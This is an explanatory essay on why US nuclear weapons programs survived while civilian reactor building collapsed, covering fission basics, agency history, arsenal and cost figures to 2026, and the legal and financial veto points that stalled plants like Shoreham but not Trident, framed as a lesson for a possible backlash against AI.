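# Why nuclear weapons programs outlasted the retreat of civilian nuclear power, and what that implies for a backlash against AI

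## What were the two nuclear programs, and how far did they part?

Nuclear fission is the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. Its two large-scale uses are producing heat to generate electricity and powering the explosion of nuclear weapons. The United States developed both after the Second World War, at first inside a single federal agency. Civilian nuclear power means reactors, usually owned by utilities, that make electricity for sale. The weapons complex is the set of laboratories, reactors and factories that design and make nuclear warheads.

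Civilian nuclear power and nuclear weapons programs began to diverge in the 1970s. American utilities stopped ordering reactors and cancelled about half of those they had ordered, and several other countries closed their reactors altogether. Protests against nuclear weapons drew larger crowds than protests against reactors, yet the United States still holds thousands of warheads and is replacing nearly every missile, submarine and bomber that carries them. Artificial intelligence also has civilian and military uses, so a public backlash might similarly restrict commercial products while armies and intelligence agencies carry on. But how far the two nuclear programs separated depends a good deal on what one counts, and they never separated completely, for reasons that begin with the physics.

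### One reaction, two machines

A neutron that strikes a nucleus of uranium-235 can split it. The split releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another fission. If k is below 1, the chain reaction dies out. At exactly 1 it runs at a constant rate, and above 1 it grows.

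A power reactor holds k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, at 1 for months, using control rods to absorb spare neutrons. The heat makes steam that drives a turbine. In a bomb, conventional explosives push the nuclear material together or compress it, so that k jumps to around 2 and the number of fissions doubles roughly every hundred-millionth of a second. About 80 doublings, which take less than a microsecond, are enough to split about a kilogram of uranium, and by then the material has blown itself apart. Most modern warheads use a fission explosion in a plutonium core, called a pit, to set off a second stage in which fusion adds much more energy.

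Natural uranium can't be used in a bomb or in the kind of reactor that American utilities bought, because only about 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235 to between 3 and 5 percent for most power reactors and to about 90 percent for weapons. Reactor fuel at the lower level cannot explode like a bomb, but the same machinery can enrich uranium for either use. Reaching 4 percent takes roughly three-quarters of the work needed to reach 90 percent, because most of the uranium-238 has to be removed to get that far.

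Plutonium is the other link. When uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, it turns within days into plutonium-239, which fissions readily, so every uranium-fueled reactor makes plutonium as it runs. Extracting it takes a chemical plant that dissolves the used fuel. Weapons designers prefer plutonium from fuel that has spent only a short time in the reactor, so the US government built special production reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, and at Savannah River, in South Carolina, instead of relying on utilities. A country with power reactors or an enrichment industry still has a head start toward a bomb, which is why people call the technology dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses.

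Material has moved between the civilian and military programs in both directions. From 1993 to 2013 American utilities bought fuel that Russia had made by diluting highly enriched uranium from its old warheads. Since 2003 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, has used its Watts Bar nuclear power station to produce tritium for American warheads. Tritium is a form of hydrogen that increases a warhead's yield, and it decays fast enough to need regular replacement.

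### One agency, then two

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to take over the laboratories and factories of the wartime bomb project. The commission had a legal monopoly at first, so no private company could own a reactor or the fuel for one. In his Atoms for Peace speech to the United Nations General Assembly in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers contribute fissile material to an international agency for peaceful use. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 then let American companies own and run reactors under license from the AEC. The country's first full-scale nuclear power station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957, with a reactor that came out of the Navy's work on ship propulsion.

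The AEC made warheads, promoted nuclear power, and judged whether reactors were safe. By the early 1970s, critics inside and outside Congress objected especially to the conflict of interest between promoting reactors and judging their safety, and the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the commission. The act moved civilian licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and nearly everything else, including the weapons complex, to an Energy Research and Development Administration, which Congress folded into the new Department of Energy in 1977. Since 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency within that department, has run the weapons complex.

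The 1974 act only partly separated the civilian program from the military one. It split the regulator from the promoter, so that utilities, unlike the warhead factories, now answered to a commission whose only business was regulation. Reactor research and warhead production stayed together in one agency, and they still share one today.

The armed forces own and operate the missiles, submarines and aircraft. *Projected Cost of U.S. Nuclear Arsenal Rises* (Reif and Bugos, 2021) describes a modernization effort spread across the Defense Department and the Energy Department's NNSA. Even presidents can confuse the two departments' roles, as Donald Trump did in 2025 when he announced that he had told the Defense Department to resume nuclear testing. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Front and Center* (2025) carried the correction that the NNSA would conduct any such test.

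Opposition to the two programs came in three waves with different targets. Between about 1957 and 1963, people protested against nuclear tests. According to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, countries have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests, over 500 of them in the atmosphere. Fallout from the atmospheric tests spread across the globe, and in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to test only underground. From the 1970s, local groups and environmental organizations fought reactors because of accidents, waste and cost. In the 1980s, the nuclear freeze campaign demanded that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons.

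### The reactor record

The American reactor boom was short. Utilities ordered about 30 reactors in 1967 and around 40 in 1973. In 1978 they ordered two, and then none for three decades. They later cancelled those two and all the others they had placed after 1973. American utilities have ordered roughly 250 power reactors since the 1950s and cancelled about half, some when construction was well along.

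Utilities had already stopped ordering new nuclear plants by March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partially melted down. The accident and the protests that followed may have affected plants under construction, but they cannot explain why the orders stopped.

Utilities kept completing reactors long after they stopped ordering them, since a plant could take ten years or more to build. They brought more than 40 reactors into service during the 1980s, but very few after that. The Tennessee Valley Authority finished one unit at Watts Bar in 1996 and a second in 2016, more than 40 years after work on it began. Georgia Power started up two new reactors at its Vogtle plant in 2023 and 2024, the only reactors ordered since 1978 that have gone into operation. The owners of two reactors of the same design at the V.C. Summer site in South Carolina abandoned construction in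 2017, after spending about $9 billion.

The US reactor fleet stopped growing, but it still operates. The country has about 95 working power reactors, roughly as many as in the mid-1980s, and they generate about twice as much electricity as they did then, mainly because operators keep them running more than 90 percent of the time. They supply nearly a fifth of the country's electricity. Germany went much further, shutting its last three reactors in 2023.

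### The weapons record

The usual measure of a nuclear arsenal is its stockpile, meaning the warheads that the armed forces hold for possible use. It excludes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. By the US government's declassified count, the American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967 and stood at about 23,000 in the mid-1980s. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates it at 3,700 in January 2026, 88 percent below the peak. The United States also had 1,342 retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, for a total inventory of 5,042.

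| United States | 1967 | Mid-1980s | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactors in operation | about 15 | just under 100 | about 95 |
| Nuclear electricity (billion kWh a year) | about 8 | about 380 | about 780 |
| Warheads in the stockpile | 31,255 | about 23,000 | 3,700 |
| Nuclear test explosions | about 40 | about 15 a year | none since 1992 |

By these counts, the weapons program is the one that shrank. Someone who saw only the table would probably guess that the public had turned against warheads and accepted reactors.

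The counts mislead, however, in two ways. First, a warhead total is a poor measure of what the warheads can do. Between 1967 and the mid-1980s the stockpile shrank because the military retired thousands of short-range and air-defense weapons, even as it roughly doubled the number of warheads on missiles and bombers that could reach the Soviet Union. Second, dismantling a warhead does not dispose of all its parts. Kristensen and Korda estimate that nearly 20,000 plutonium pits are stored at the Pantex plant in Texas, in addition to those inside intact warheads.

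Testing is the weapons activity that most clearly stopped. TASS's *Russian, Chinese, US leaders could agree on new nuclear arms limitation measures*, a Russian state agency report that relies on American experts for its figures, counts 1,030 American tests out of 2,056 worldwide and dates the last American one to September 23, 1992, at the Nevada Test Site. Congress imposed a moratorium the following month. It came so abruptly that Icecap, a joint test with Britain, was nearly ready to fire and its tower was already standing, according to Kimball (2026) in *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right*.

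The United States fielded new delivery systems less regularly. In the 1980s, at the height of the freeze campaign and just after it, the country introduced the MX missile, the B-1 bomber and the Trident submarines. After that, according to *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2023 to 2032* by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that estimates the cost of policies for Congress, the country fielded no new nuclear weapons or delivery systems for several decades and chose to extend the life of old ones. The ages of today's forces fit this account. In Kristensen and Korda's inventory, the B-52H bomber dates from 1961, the older of the two warhead fittings on the Minuteman III missile from 1979, and the B-2 bomber from 1994. For about twenty years after the Cold War, then, the weapons program consisted mostly of skilled people keeping old equipment working.

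Modernization now covers nearly the whole American force. It means replacing or upgrading warheads and the systems that carry them, whether or not their number grows. The Sentinel missile is to replace Minuteman III, the Columbia-class submarine the Ohio class, and the B-21 bomber the B-2. The NNSA is developing the W93, which Kristensen and Korda describe as the first new American warhead design to enter service since the end of the Cold War, with a first production unit tentatively due in the mid-2030s. The United States is also developing a new nuclear cruise missile for ships and submarines, although it pledged in 1992 not to. That missile could bring the first significant rise in the stockpile since 1996, depending on which warhead the government picks for it.

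Kristensen and Korda report that Sentinel is at least four years late and about 81 percent over its original cost. The Air Force will have to keep Minuteman III going until at least 2050. The first Columbia submarine is about 17 months behind schedule. Big reactor projects have also had delays and cost overruns, which ended the one at V.C. Summer. The Defense Department reviewed Sentinel in 2024 and kept it.

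Projected spending has climbed with each new estimate. Congress requires CBO to project the ten-year cost of nuclear forces every two years, and the figures have run as follows:

- $400 billion for 2017–2026 and $494 billion for 2019–2028, both from CBO's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2019 to 2028*;
- $634 billion for 2021–2030, as Reif and Bugos reported;
- $756 billion for 2023–2032;
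- $946 billion for 2025–2034, or about $95 billion a year, in CBO's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025).

The total has more than doubled in eight years, but that doesn't mean the program has doubled. Each projection starts two years later than the one before, so it drops two cheap years and adds two expensive ones, when the new submarines and missiles are in production. General inflation also raises the total. ExchangeMonitor's *CBO report looks at escalating costs of U.S. nuclear forces* (2025) divides the latest figure into $817 billion of planned budgets and $129 billion that CBO added for expected overruns, because such programs have habitually gone over budget. But Landay, reporting for Reuters, noted that the total leaves out the 81 percent overrun on Sentinel, so it may well be too low.

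Of the $817 billion, CBO (2025) assigned $357 billion to operating and sustaining the forces and $460 billion to modernizing delivery systems and warheads, the weapons complex, and command and communications. The division is slightly imprecise. According to CBO's *Approaches for Managing the Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2017 to 2046*, the Defense Department counts incremental upgrades as "sustainment", including some that add capability, and uses "modernization" for a complete refurbishment or a new version. Even so, more than half of the planned money is for renewal, which is hard to reconcile with the decline that the warhead count suggests.

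### The world's arsenals at the end of 2026

Worldwide, too, the trend depends on the measure. Kristensen and Korda estimate that nine countries held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, of which 9,745 were in military stockpiles and 4,012 were deployed, meaning on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The total was 54 lower than a year earlier, but stockpiles had grown by 131 warheads and deployments by 100. The total fell only because Russia and the United States kept dismantling warheads they had already retired. SIPRI warns in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that this decline will probably reverse in the coming years, as dismantlement slows and deployment speeds up.

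A good part of the year's rise in stockpiles reflects better information about warheads that may have existed all along. Russia accounts for 91 of the 131 extra warheads, and Kristensen and Korda attribute the Russian increase largely to their own reassessment of how many short-range weapons Russia has. The firmer increases are smaller, at about 20 warheads in China and about 10 each in India and North Korea. The American stockpile did not change. China's stockpile is growing the fastest, but SIPRI calculates that even 1,000 Chinese warheads by 2030 would be only about a quarter of the Russian or the American stockpile.

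The United States also keeps nuclear bombs in Europe. Kristensen and Korda estimate that 100 to 120 are at air bases there, including bases in Germany and Italy, which have both closed all their power reactors.

Until February 2026, the New START treaty capped the two largest nuclear arsenals. The United States and Russia signed it in 2010, and it was the last surviving arms control agreement limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear forces. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026), the treaty allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 800 launchers and bombers in all, and up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted them further.

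Kristensen and Korda's estimate of 1,770 deployed American warheads is above the treaty limit, but it doesn't show a breach because the two numbers measure different things. The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry, and ignored short-range weapons. Only about 1,370 of the 1,770 are on ballistic missiles.

With the treaty gone, the United States could deploy more warheads without building new ones, because it has 1,930 in reserve. Each Minuteman III missile carries one warhead, although some can carry up to three, and half of the warheads for the Minuteman force are in storage. SIPRI says the United States may increase its deployments by loading more warheads onto existing launchers and reactivating empty ones, among other steps, and that American advocates are pressing for such measures in response to China. The treaty's expiry also ended the exchange of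 official data on which outside estimates partly relied.

No replacement is in sight. Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that Trump let the treaty lapse and turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep to its central limits in the meantime. Trump's secretary of state called for a new agreement that includes China. On November 19, 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a "dialogue" on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no limits and opened no negotiations. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for reductions, called this "woefully insufficient." European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* gives a more favorable reading of the joint wording, as a possible foundation for later talks. It also notes that Washington and Moscow still carry out a range of risk-reduction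 measures from the Cold War, such as advance notice of missile launches. Those measures help prevent misunderstandings but do not limit the number of warheads.

The status of American testing is less clear. On October 30, 2025, Trump wrote on social media that he had told the Department of War, his administration's name for the Defense Department, to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis," as quoted by the Hoover Institution. He could have meant missile test flights or subcritical experiments, both of which the United States already conducts, or nuclear explosions. Subcritical experiments put plutonium under extreme pressure while k stays below 1, so no self-sustaining chain reaction occurs. A test explosion, even a tiny one, pushes k above 1, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits it. The United States has signed the treaty but never ratified it. It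 is one of nine states whose missing ratifications keep the treaty out of force, according to *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, a guide to the treaty from the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Russia joined the nine in 2023 by withdrawing its ratification.

Officials have since described different kinds of test. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, spoke of subcritical tests. In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, said that the country was ready to conduct low-yield explosions to match the secret ones it accuses China and Russia of carrying out, as Tandon (2026) reported for AFP in *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*. China and Russia deny the charge, and Kimball notes that the available seismic data on the alleged Chinese test are inconclusive. AFSA, the association of American diplomats, cites Jill Hruby, a former head of the NNSA, who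 judges that low-yield tests would provide more information but are not needed to maintain the stockpile. Kimball also describes an internal NNSA planning document from February 2026 that calls for the president's directive to be carried out before the end of 2028 but does not settle what kind of test would satisfy it. By August, Yeaw was defending preparations for explosive tests, as Salem (2026) reported in *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*.

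The NNSA set off an underground explosion in Nevada on September 30, 2026, using chemical explosives and no nuclear material. Its purpose, according to NNSA (2026), was to improve the detection of other countries' low-yield tests. As of November 2026, the administration had not said whether the tests Trump ordered would be explosive, and the 1992 moratorium had held for 34 years.

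## How could opponents stop a reactor, and why did the same means not reach weapons?

An American utility in the 1970s had to satisfy several bodies before it could build a reactor, run it and charge customers for it. Political scientists use the term "veto point" for any stage at which a court, regulator, legislature or local authority can block or delay a project. A weapons project had far fewer veto points. Its opponents sometimes got into court, but even when judges found fault with the government's paperwork, they let the work continue. Congress was the only outside body that could reliably stop a weapon.

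Two projects that began in 1966 show the difference. That year the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO), an investor-owned utility, chose Shoreham, on the north shore of Long Island, as the site for a reactor, and the Defense Department began a secret study of future missile systems. The study led to Trident, a fleet of submarines that each carry 24 long-range nuclear missiles, with a base at Bangor, Washington. Both projects needed reactors, because a reactor powers each Trident submarine.

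| Stage | Shoreham reactor | Trident submarines |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to build | Federal permit in 1973, after hearings that began in 1970 | The Navy's own decision; building at Bangor began in 1974 |
| Environmental review | A condition of the federal license | A court found the Navy's statement inadequate in 1976 but let building continue |
| Recovering the cost | State commission disallowed about $1.4 billion | Congress voted the money each year |
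| Borrowing | LILCO came close to bankruptcy in 1984 | No lenders |
| Evacuation plan | Suffolk County refused to adopt one in 1983 | No local approval needed |
| State power | New York took over the plant in order to close it | States cannot regulate federal weapons work |
| Outcome | Finished in 1984, never sold electricity | First patrol in 1982; 18 submarines by 1997 |

### Licenses and hearings

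The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required a utility to get a construction permit before building a reactor and an operating license before running it. The AEC's staff and a 15-member advisory committee reviewed the utility's safety report, according to the Seventh Circuit's 1975 ruling on the Bailly plant, *515 F.2d 513*. A licensing board then held a public hearing. Local groups could join the hearing as parties, question the utility's witnesses, call their own, and appeal the result to the federal courts.

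At Shoreham, a group of north shore residents did all of this. LILCO applied for a construction permit in 1968, the hearings opened in September 1970, and the AEC issued the permit in April 1973.

Regulators rarely refused a license. In 2013 the NRC turned down a third reactor at Calvert Cliffs, in Maryland, because the French utility EDF owned the applicant and American law bars foreign control of a reactor. Utility Dive reported that this was the first denial of a commercial reactor license the commission had ever upheld. Courts were no stricter. The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt noted in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986) that no appeals court in the United States or West Germany had permanently revoked a license to build or run a nuclear plant.

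But a hearing took time, and the delay could stop a reactor even if opponents lost their case. At Bailly, on the Indiana shore of Lake Michigan, the utility applied for its license in August 1970. Opponents persuaded the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, to set aside the construction permit in 1975, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling within months. The utility gave up in 1981 with little more than foundation work done, after its cost estimate had risen roughly tenfold.

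No outside agency licensed any part of Trident. The NRC has no authority over naval reactors, which the Navy and the Department of Energy oversee through a joint office, and the Defense Department chose the missile, submarine and base itself. The most detailed public account of those choices is in *Concerned About Trident v. Rumsfeld* (1977), a lawsuit over the base decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. A secret study recommended a new submarine missile in 1967, and the Navy ordered development to begin in February 1968. By 1970 planners assumed that all the submarines would use one purpose-built base. They cut 89 possible sites to 19 and then to four, of which only Bangor was on the Pacific, the Navy's preferred ocean. The Navy had already tentatively picked Bangor's county when local people testified on a draft environmental statement in April 1974.

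### Environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since January 1, 1970, requires federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. An agency can still approve a harmful project, but it must first study the harm and the alternatives, and opponents can sue if the study is inadequate.

The AEC had always considered only radiation, and at first it read NEPA narrowly. Opponents of the original Calvert Cliffs plant, on Chesapeake Bay, objected that the commission was ignoring other effects, such as reactors' discharge of warm water. They won in July 1971, when the D.C. Circuit held in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* that courts could make agencies follow NEPA's procedures. The court wrote that the AEC had to raise environmental questions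 itself at every stage, rather than sit back "like an umpire" and settle whatever disputes the parties brought to a hearing. It also had to weigh each plant's benefits against its environmental harm.

James Schlesinger, the AEC's new chairman, announced in August that he would not appeal, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 8*. The society's companion article on delay uses papers from the AEC and engineering firms to estimate that the decision added two years to plant construction. POWER's *A Half-Century of Reliability* also gives two years, added to a nominal six. Both publications come from the industry, which has some interest in blaming regulation, but a delay of about that length is plausible because every plant suddenly needed a full environmental study.

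NEPA also applied to weapons. That autumn, opponents asked the courts to stop the largest underground test the United States ever carried out, on Amchitka Island in Alaska, because of flaws in the AEC's environmental statement. The courts refused on the eve of the explosion. Schlesinger, the defendant in that case, became secretary of defense in 1973, so he was also the first named defendant when Concerned About Trident sued over the Bangor base. The group had about 400 members, 145 of them in the surrounding county, and national organizations such as Friends of the Earth joined the suit.

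The Navy argued on appeal that NEPA "cannot possibly apply" to strategic military decisions. The D.C. Circuit rejected that argument in October 1976. The judges held that Congress had written the law for all federal agencies, and that the Defense Department's own regulations accepted this. They also found two defects in the Navy's statement. Its three pages on alternatives did not mention their environmental effects, and its forecasts stopped in 1981, when the base was due to open, so they left out the effects of operating it. The court gave the Navy 120 days to fix the statement but did not order construction to stop.

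Judge Edward Tamm reasoned that the Navy had acted in good faith and had weighed the environment properly in going ahead with a "strategically important project". Judge Harold Leventhal had "grave doubts" about whether the Navy had complied with NEPA when it settled on a single base, and he thought the timing of its review unsound. But he distinguished the case from a river or harbor project because further delay might injure the nation's defenses, and he did not think the Navy's violation was gross enough to override the strategic considerations. Environmental Law Reporter's *NEPA and National Defense* (1976) concluded that strategic projects had to obey the statute, but that courts were apparently less willing to halt one that broke it.

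The projects in the two D.C. Circuit decisions were both already under way when NEPA took effect. The AEC had issued the construction permit for Calvert Cliffs in 1969, but the court would not let the agency put off the environmental review until the plant was ready for an operating license. With Trident, Leventhal counted the early start in the Navy's favor, though he conceded that environmental concerns might have tipped the decision if the Navy had considered them in time.

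The court also refused to require a single statement covering the whole Trident program, although three years earlier it had required one for the AEC's program to develop breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they use. The judges said breeders were a new technology that might spread across the country, whereas Trident built on an existing submarine force and Bangor would probably be its only base. They also foresaw no plan for more than ten submarines. The Navy went on to build 18 and opened a second Trident base at Kings Bay, Georgia, next to St. Marys, which was one of the four sites it had originally considered.

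Secrecy protected weapons more than judicial caution did. In the late 1970s the Navy built 48 earth-covered magazines at West Loch, on Oahu, Hawaii, to hold ammunition and weapons. It admitted that the magazines could store nuclear weapons but, under its own rules, would neither confirm nor deny that they did. A preliminary assessment found no significant environmental impact, so the Navy did not write a full environmental impact statement. A Catholic peace group and others sued in March 1978. They pointed out that West Loch was close to three airfields and that an aircraft accident there could cause a nuclear accident.

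As a compromise, the appeals court told the Navy to publish a "hypothetical" statement about the effects of storing nuclear weapons at West Loch, without revealing whether it meant to store them there. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in December 1981, in *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii*, because NEPA makes publication subject to the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts properly classified material. The Navy might still have to write a statement for its own use, but only if it actually proposed to store nuclear weapons at West Loch. Whether it did was secret, so no court could determine whether the Navy had to write a statement, and its compliance was "beyond judicial scrutiny".

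No justice dissented, but Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice William Brennan, wrote separately that the duty to study classified proposals was clearer than the majority had suggested, and that the military must release whatever parts it could. Even under Blackmun's reading, opponents could not check the classified part. At Calvert Cliffs, opponents had leverage because publication let them compare what the agency wrote with what the law required.

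### Customers, lenders and Congress

A license allowed a utility to run a reactor but did not pay for it. Most American utilities were local monopolies, and a state commission set their prices by a formula that in outline runs:

revenue allowed = operating costs + (rate of return × rate base)

The rate base is the capital that the commission accepts as prudently spent and useful to customers. A plant under construction was usually not included, so the owner borrowed to build it and could not start recovering the money until the plant ran. If the commission then judged part of the spending imprudent, shareholders lost that part.

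Delay was so effective because interest kept accruing on the money a utility had borrowed to build a plant. A utility that had borrowed $3 billion at 10 percent owed another $300 million after one idle year, and about $1.4 billion in total interest after four. Even if opponents lost a hearing, they could raise the utility's costs by prolonging it.

Opponents were far from the only cause of delay or expense. Inflation and interest rates rose steeply in the 1970s. Electricity demand had grown by about 7 percent a year before 1973, but growth then slowed sharply, so many utilities were building plants they no longer needed. Protest damaged projects that were already weak, because it raised costs that private owners had to bear.

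LILCO's own management added to Shoreham's cost. The company first estimated around $70 million, for a smaller reactor, and the plant ultimately cost about $5.5 billion. In 1985 New York's Public Service Commission found that mismanagement accounted for about $1.4 billion of the cost and barred LILCO from charging customers for that amount.

Lenders could foresee these problems. By 1984 LILCO had stopped paying dividends and was close to bankruptcy. The year before, a consortium of public utilities in Washington State had defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds for two reactors it had abandoned. It was the largest municipal default in American history at the time, yet nuclear-armed Trident submarines continued to sail from the same state.

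Protest and financial pressure combined against the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire. In 1977, more than 2,000 people demonstrated there and police arrested over 1,400, according to the activist website Waging Nonviolence. The website acknowledges that the campaign failed locally, because one of the two planned reactors eventually ran. Orders for new plants had collapsed before the demonstration, so the dates don't support the website's claim that the campaign brought about the national halt in new plants. A fight over electricity bills probably hurt Seabrook more. In 1978 New Hampshire elected a governor who had campaigned against charging customers for an unfinished plant, and the state banned the practice the next year. The plant's main owner went bankrupt in January 1988, days after the state's supreme court upheld the ban.

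Trident had no customers or lenders. Congress funded it through annual appropriations, which, unlike a bond issue, gave opponents a new chance every year. They came close early on, in September 1973, when the Senate rejected an attempt to slow the program by 49 votes to 47. After that, the money already spent, the shipyard jobs and the Soviet threat were all reasons to continue, and the same committees took up the question each year.

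Delay did not endanger Trident the way it endangered reactors. In December 1971 the secretary of defense set the first firm deployment date, 1978, but the first patrol did not begin until October 1982. Taxpayers covered the extra cost. No commission could later rule part of the spending imprudent and make an owner absorb it, and no bank could refuse the next loan.

Congress could stop a nuclear project. In 1983 it cut off money for the demonstration breeder reactor at Clinch River, Tennessee, a civilian project that, like a weapon, depended on federal funds. But opponents of a federal project had to win over enough of Congress, while the opponents of Shoreham got most of the way to stopping that plant with the support of a county government.

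### Neighbors and states

After the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC ruled in 1980 that no reactor could run at full power without an emergency plan for everyone within about ten miles. Utilities relied on local governments to write and carry out these plans, which gave counties a say in a decision that federal law had kept from them. In February 1983 the Suffolk County legislature voted 15 to 1 that no plan could protect the people around Shoreham. Long Island is narrow, and residents east of the plant would have had to drive towards it to leave. Governor Mario Cuomo backed the county and ordered state officials not to approve a plan drawn up by LILCO.

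The crankshaft in one of the plant's emergency generators also broke that year. LILCO completed the reactor in 1984 and the next year got a license to test it at 5 percent of full power. The company proposed to have its own employees direct evacuation traffic, but a state court held that it had no authority to do so.

The NRC eventually licensed Shoreham despite the county's refusal. In 1987 it changed its rules so that it could accept a utility's emergency plan even if local officials would not cooperate, on the assumption that they would help in a real emergency. It gave Shoreham a full-power license in April 1989, but by then LILCO had already agreed to hand the plant to the state for one dollar, in exchange for rate increases that would restore the company's finances.

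Seabrook had the same dispute, over towns across the border in Massachusetts, but the reactor got its license in 1990 and ran. Refusing an evacuation plan caused several years of delay. Whether that was enough to stop a reactor depended on what the owner could still afford and whether the state offered the owner a way to give up the plant.

The neighbors of a weapons base had no comparable means of stopping it. The Navy already owned the land at Bangor, and it did not need Kitsap County to approve an emergency plan before the submarines arrived. The county also depended heavily on naval jobs, as the D.C. Circuit observed. Its main worry in the public record was whether some 30,000 newcomers would pay enough tax to cover the services they needed. When the first Trident submarine reached Bangor in August 1982, protesters tried to block it with small boats, and the Coast Guard cleared them.

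Another group of neighbors went to court. In 1983 the United States prepared to deploy 96 nuclear cruise missiles at Greenham Common, an American air base about 60 miles west of London, where women had been camping in protest since 1981. On November 9, thirteen of the women and two members of Congress sued in New York to stop the deployment. They argued that the missiles made nuclear war more likely and so violated international law and the US Constitution. The missiles began to arrive five days later. The court twice refused to issue an emergency order.

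In July 1984 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York dismissed *Greenham Women Against Cruise Missiles v. Reagan* (1984) without a trial. The judge relied on the political question doctrine, under which federal courts leave some disputes to the president and Congress. He did not accept the government's broadest claim, that the Constitution commits every such matter to the president, because the plaintiffs were asking whether the deployment was legal, not whether it was wise. But to rule on that, he would have had to decide whether the missiles increased the risk of war, as the plaintiffs said, or deterred it, as the government said. He found no manageable standard for a court to settle that question, and much of the evidence would be secret. He also noted that Congress had appropriated money for the missiles.

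The Second Circuit upheld the dismissal in a few paragraphs in *Greenham Women Against Cruise Missiles v. Reagan* (1985). It went further than the trial judge by holding that the Constitution committed the issue to the other branches. The Center for Constitutional Rights, which brought the suit, notes in its account of the same title that no court ever discussed the merits.

Judging a reactor's safety also means predicting rare disasters. But Congress had given that job to an expert commission, which applied a legal standard in hearings, so a reviewing court only had to decide whether the commission had done its work properly. The risk of starting a war had no comparable commission or standard.

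Courts kept a narrow role where Congress had asked for an environmental study of a weapon. In a case about basing the MX missile, an appeals court ruled that judges could review whether the Air Force had complied with the National Environmental Policy Act, but not the decision to deploy the missile (Environmental Law Reporter, 1987). The full appeals court later vacated that opinion.

States had their own means of stopping reactors. In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a proven way to dispose of their high-level waste permanently. Two utilities argued that only federal regulators could decide this, but the Supreme Court disagreed in 1983 in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission*. The justices held that federal law reserved radiation safety to the NRC, but that states had always decided whether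 they needed a power plant and whether it made economic sense. California said it was worried about the cost of plants that might have to shut down when their waste storage filled up, and the court accepted that reason.

A state could not make the same argument about a warhead, because states don't buy warheads and their commissions don't set the price. The Constitution also bars states from regulating federal operations unless Congress consents. Voters in Oakland, California, passed an ordinance against nuclear weapons work in 1988, and a federal court struck it down two years later. Congress eventually consented to state regulation of hazardous waste at federal sites, which gave states and local groups some leverage over the warhead factories.

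A utility that was likely to win any particular dispute might still reasonably decline to start another plant, because each plant had to pass several stages. A project with a 90 percent chance of passing each of six independent stages has only about a 53 percent chance of passing them all. The figure is only illustrative, since the real stages were not independent and most of them ended in approval.

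### Open states and strong states

Kitschelt compared opponents of reactors in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany to explain why movements with similar aims got such different results. The alliances in favor of nuclear power were much alike in all four countries early on, so he looked instead to how each state made and carried out its decisions.

Openness, as he used the term, is how easily new demands get into politics, for instance through small parties, an independent legislature or access to officials. Capacity is how well the state carries out its policies. It depends on how centralized the government is, how much control it has over industry, and how far courts can interfere.

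| | High capacity | Low capacity |
|---|---|---|
| **Open to demands** | Sweden | United States |
| **Closed to demands** | France | West Germany |

How open a state is to its opponents shapes their tactics. They lobby, sue and run candidates if the state is responsive, and occupy building sites and fight the police if it isn't. What they achieve is also shaped by the state's capacity to carry out its policies. The Swedish government included its opponents in the debate, held a referendum in 1980, and turned toward an eventual phase-out. The French government excluded them and kept building. In the United States and West Germany, the state could neither settle the dispute nor push its program through, and projects stalled.

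Kitschelt considered a rival explanation, that governments shield nuclear power from protest when they have no strong oil industry to fall back on. It fits France and the United States but not Sweden and West Germany, which had weak energy industries yet retreated from a full commitment to nuclear power.

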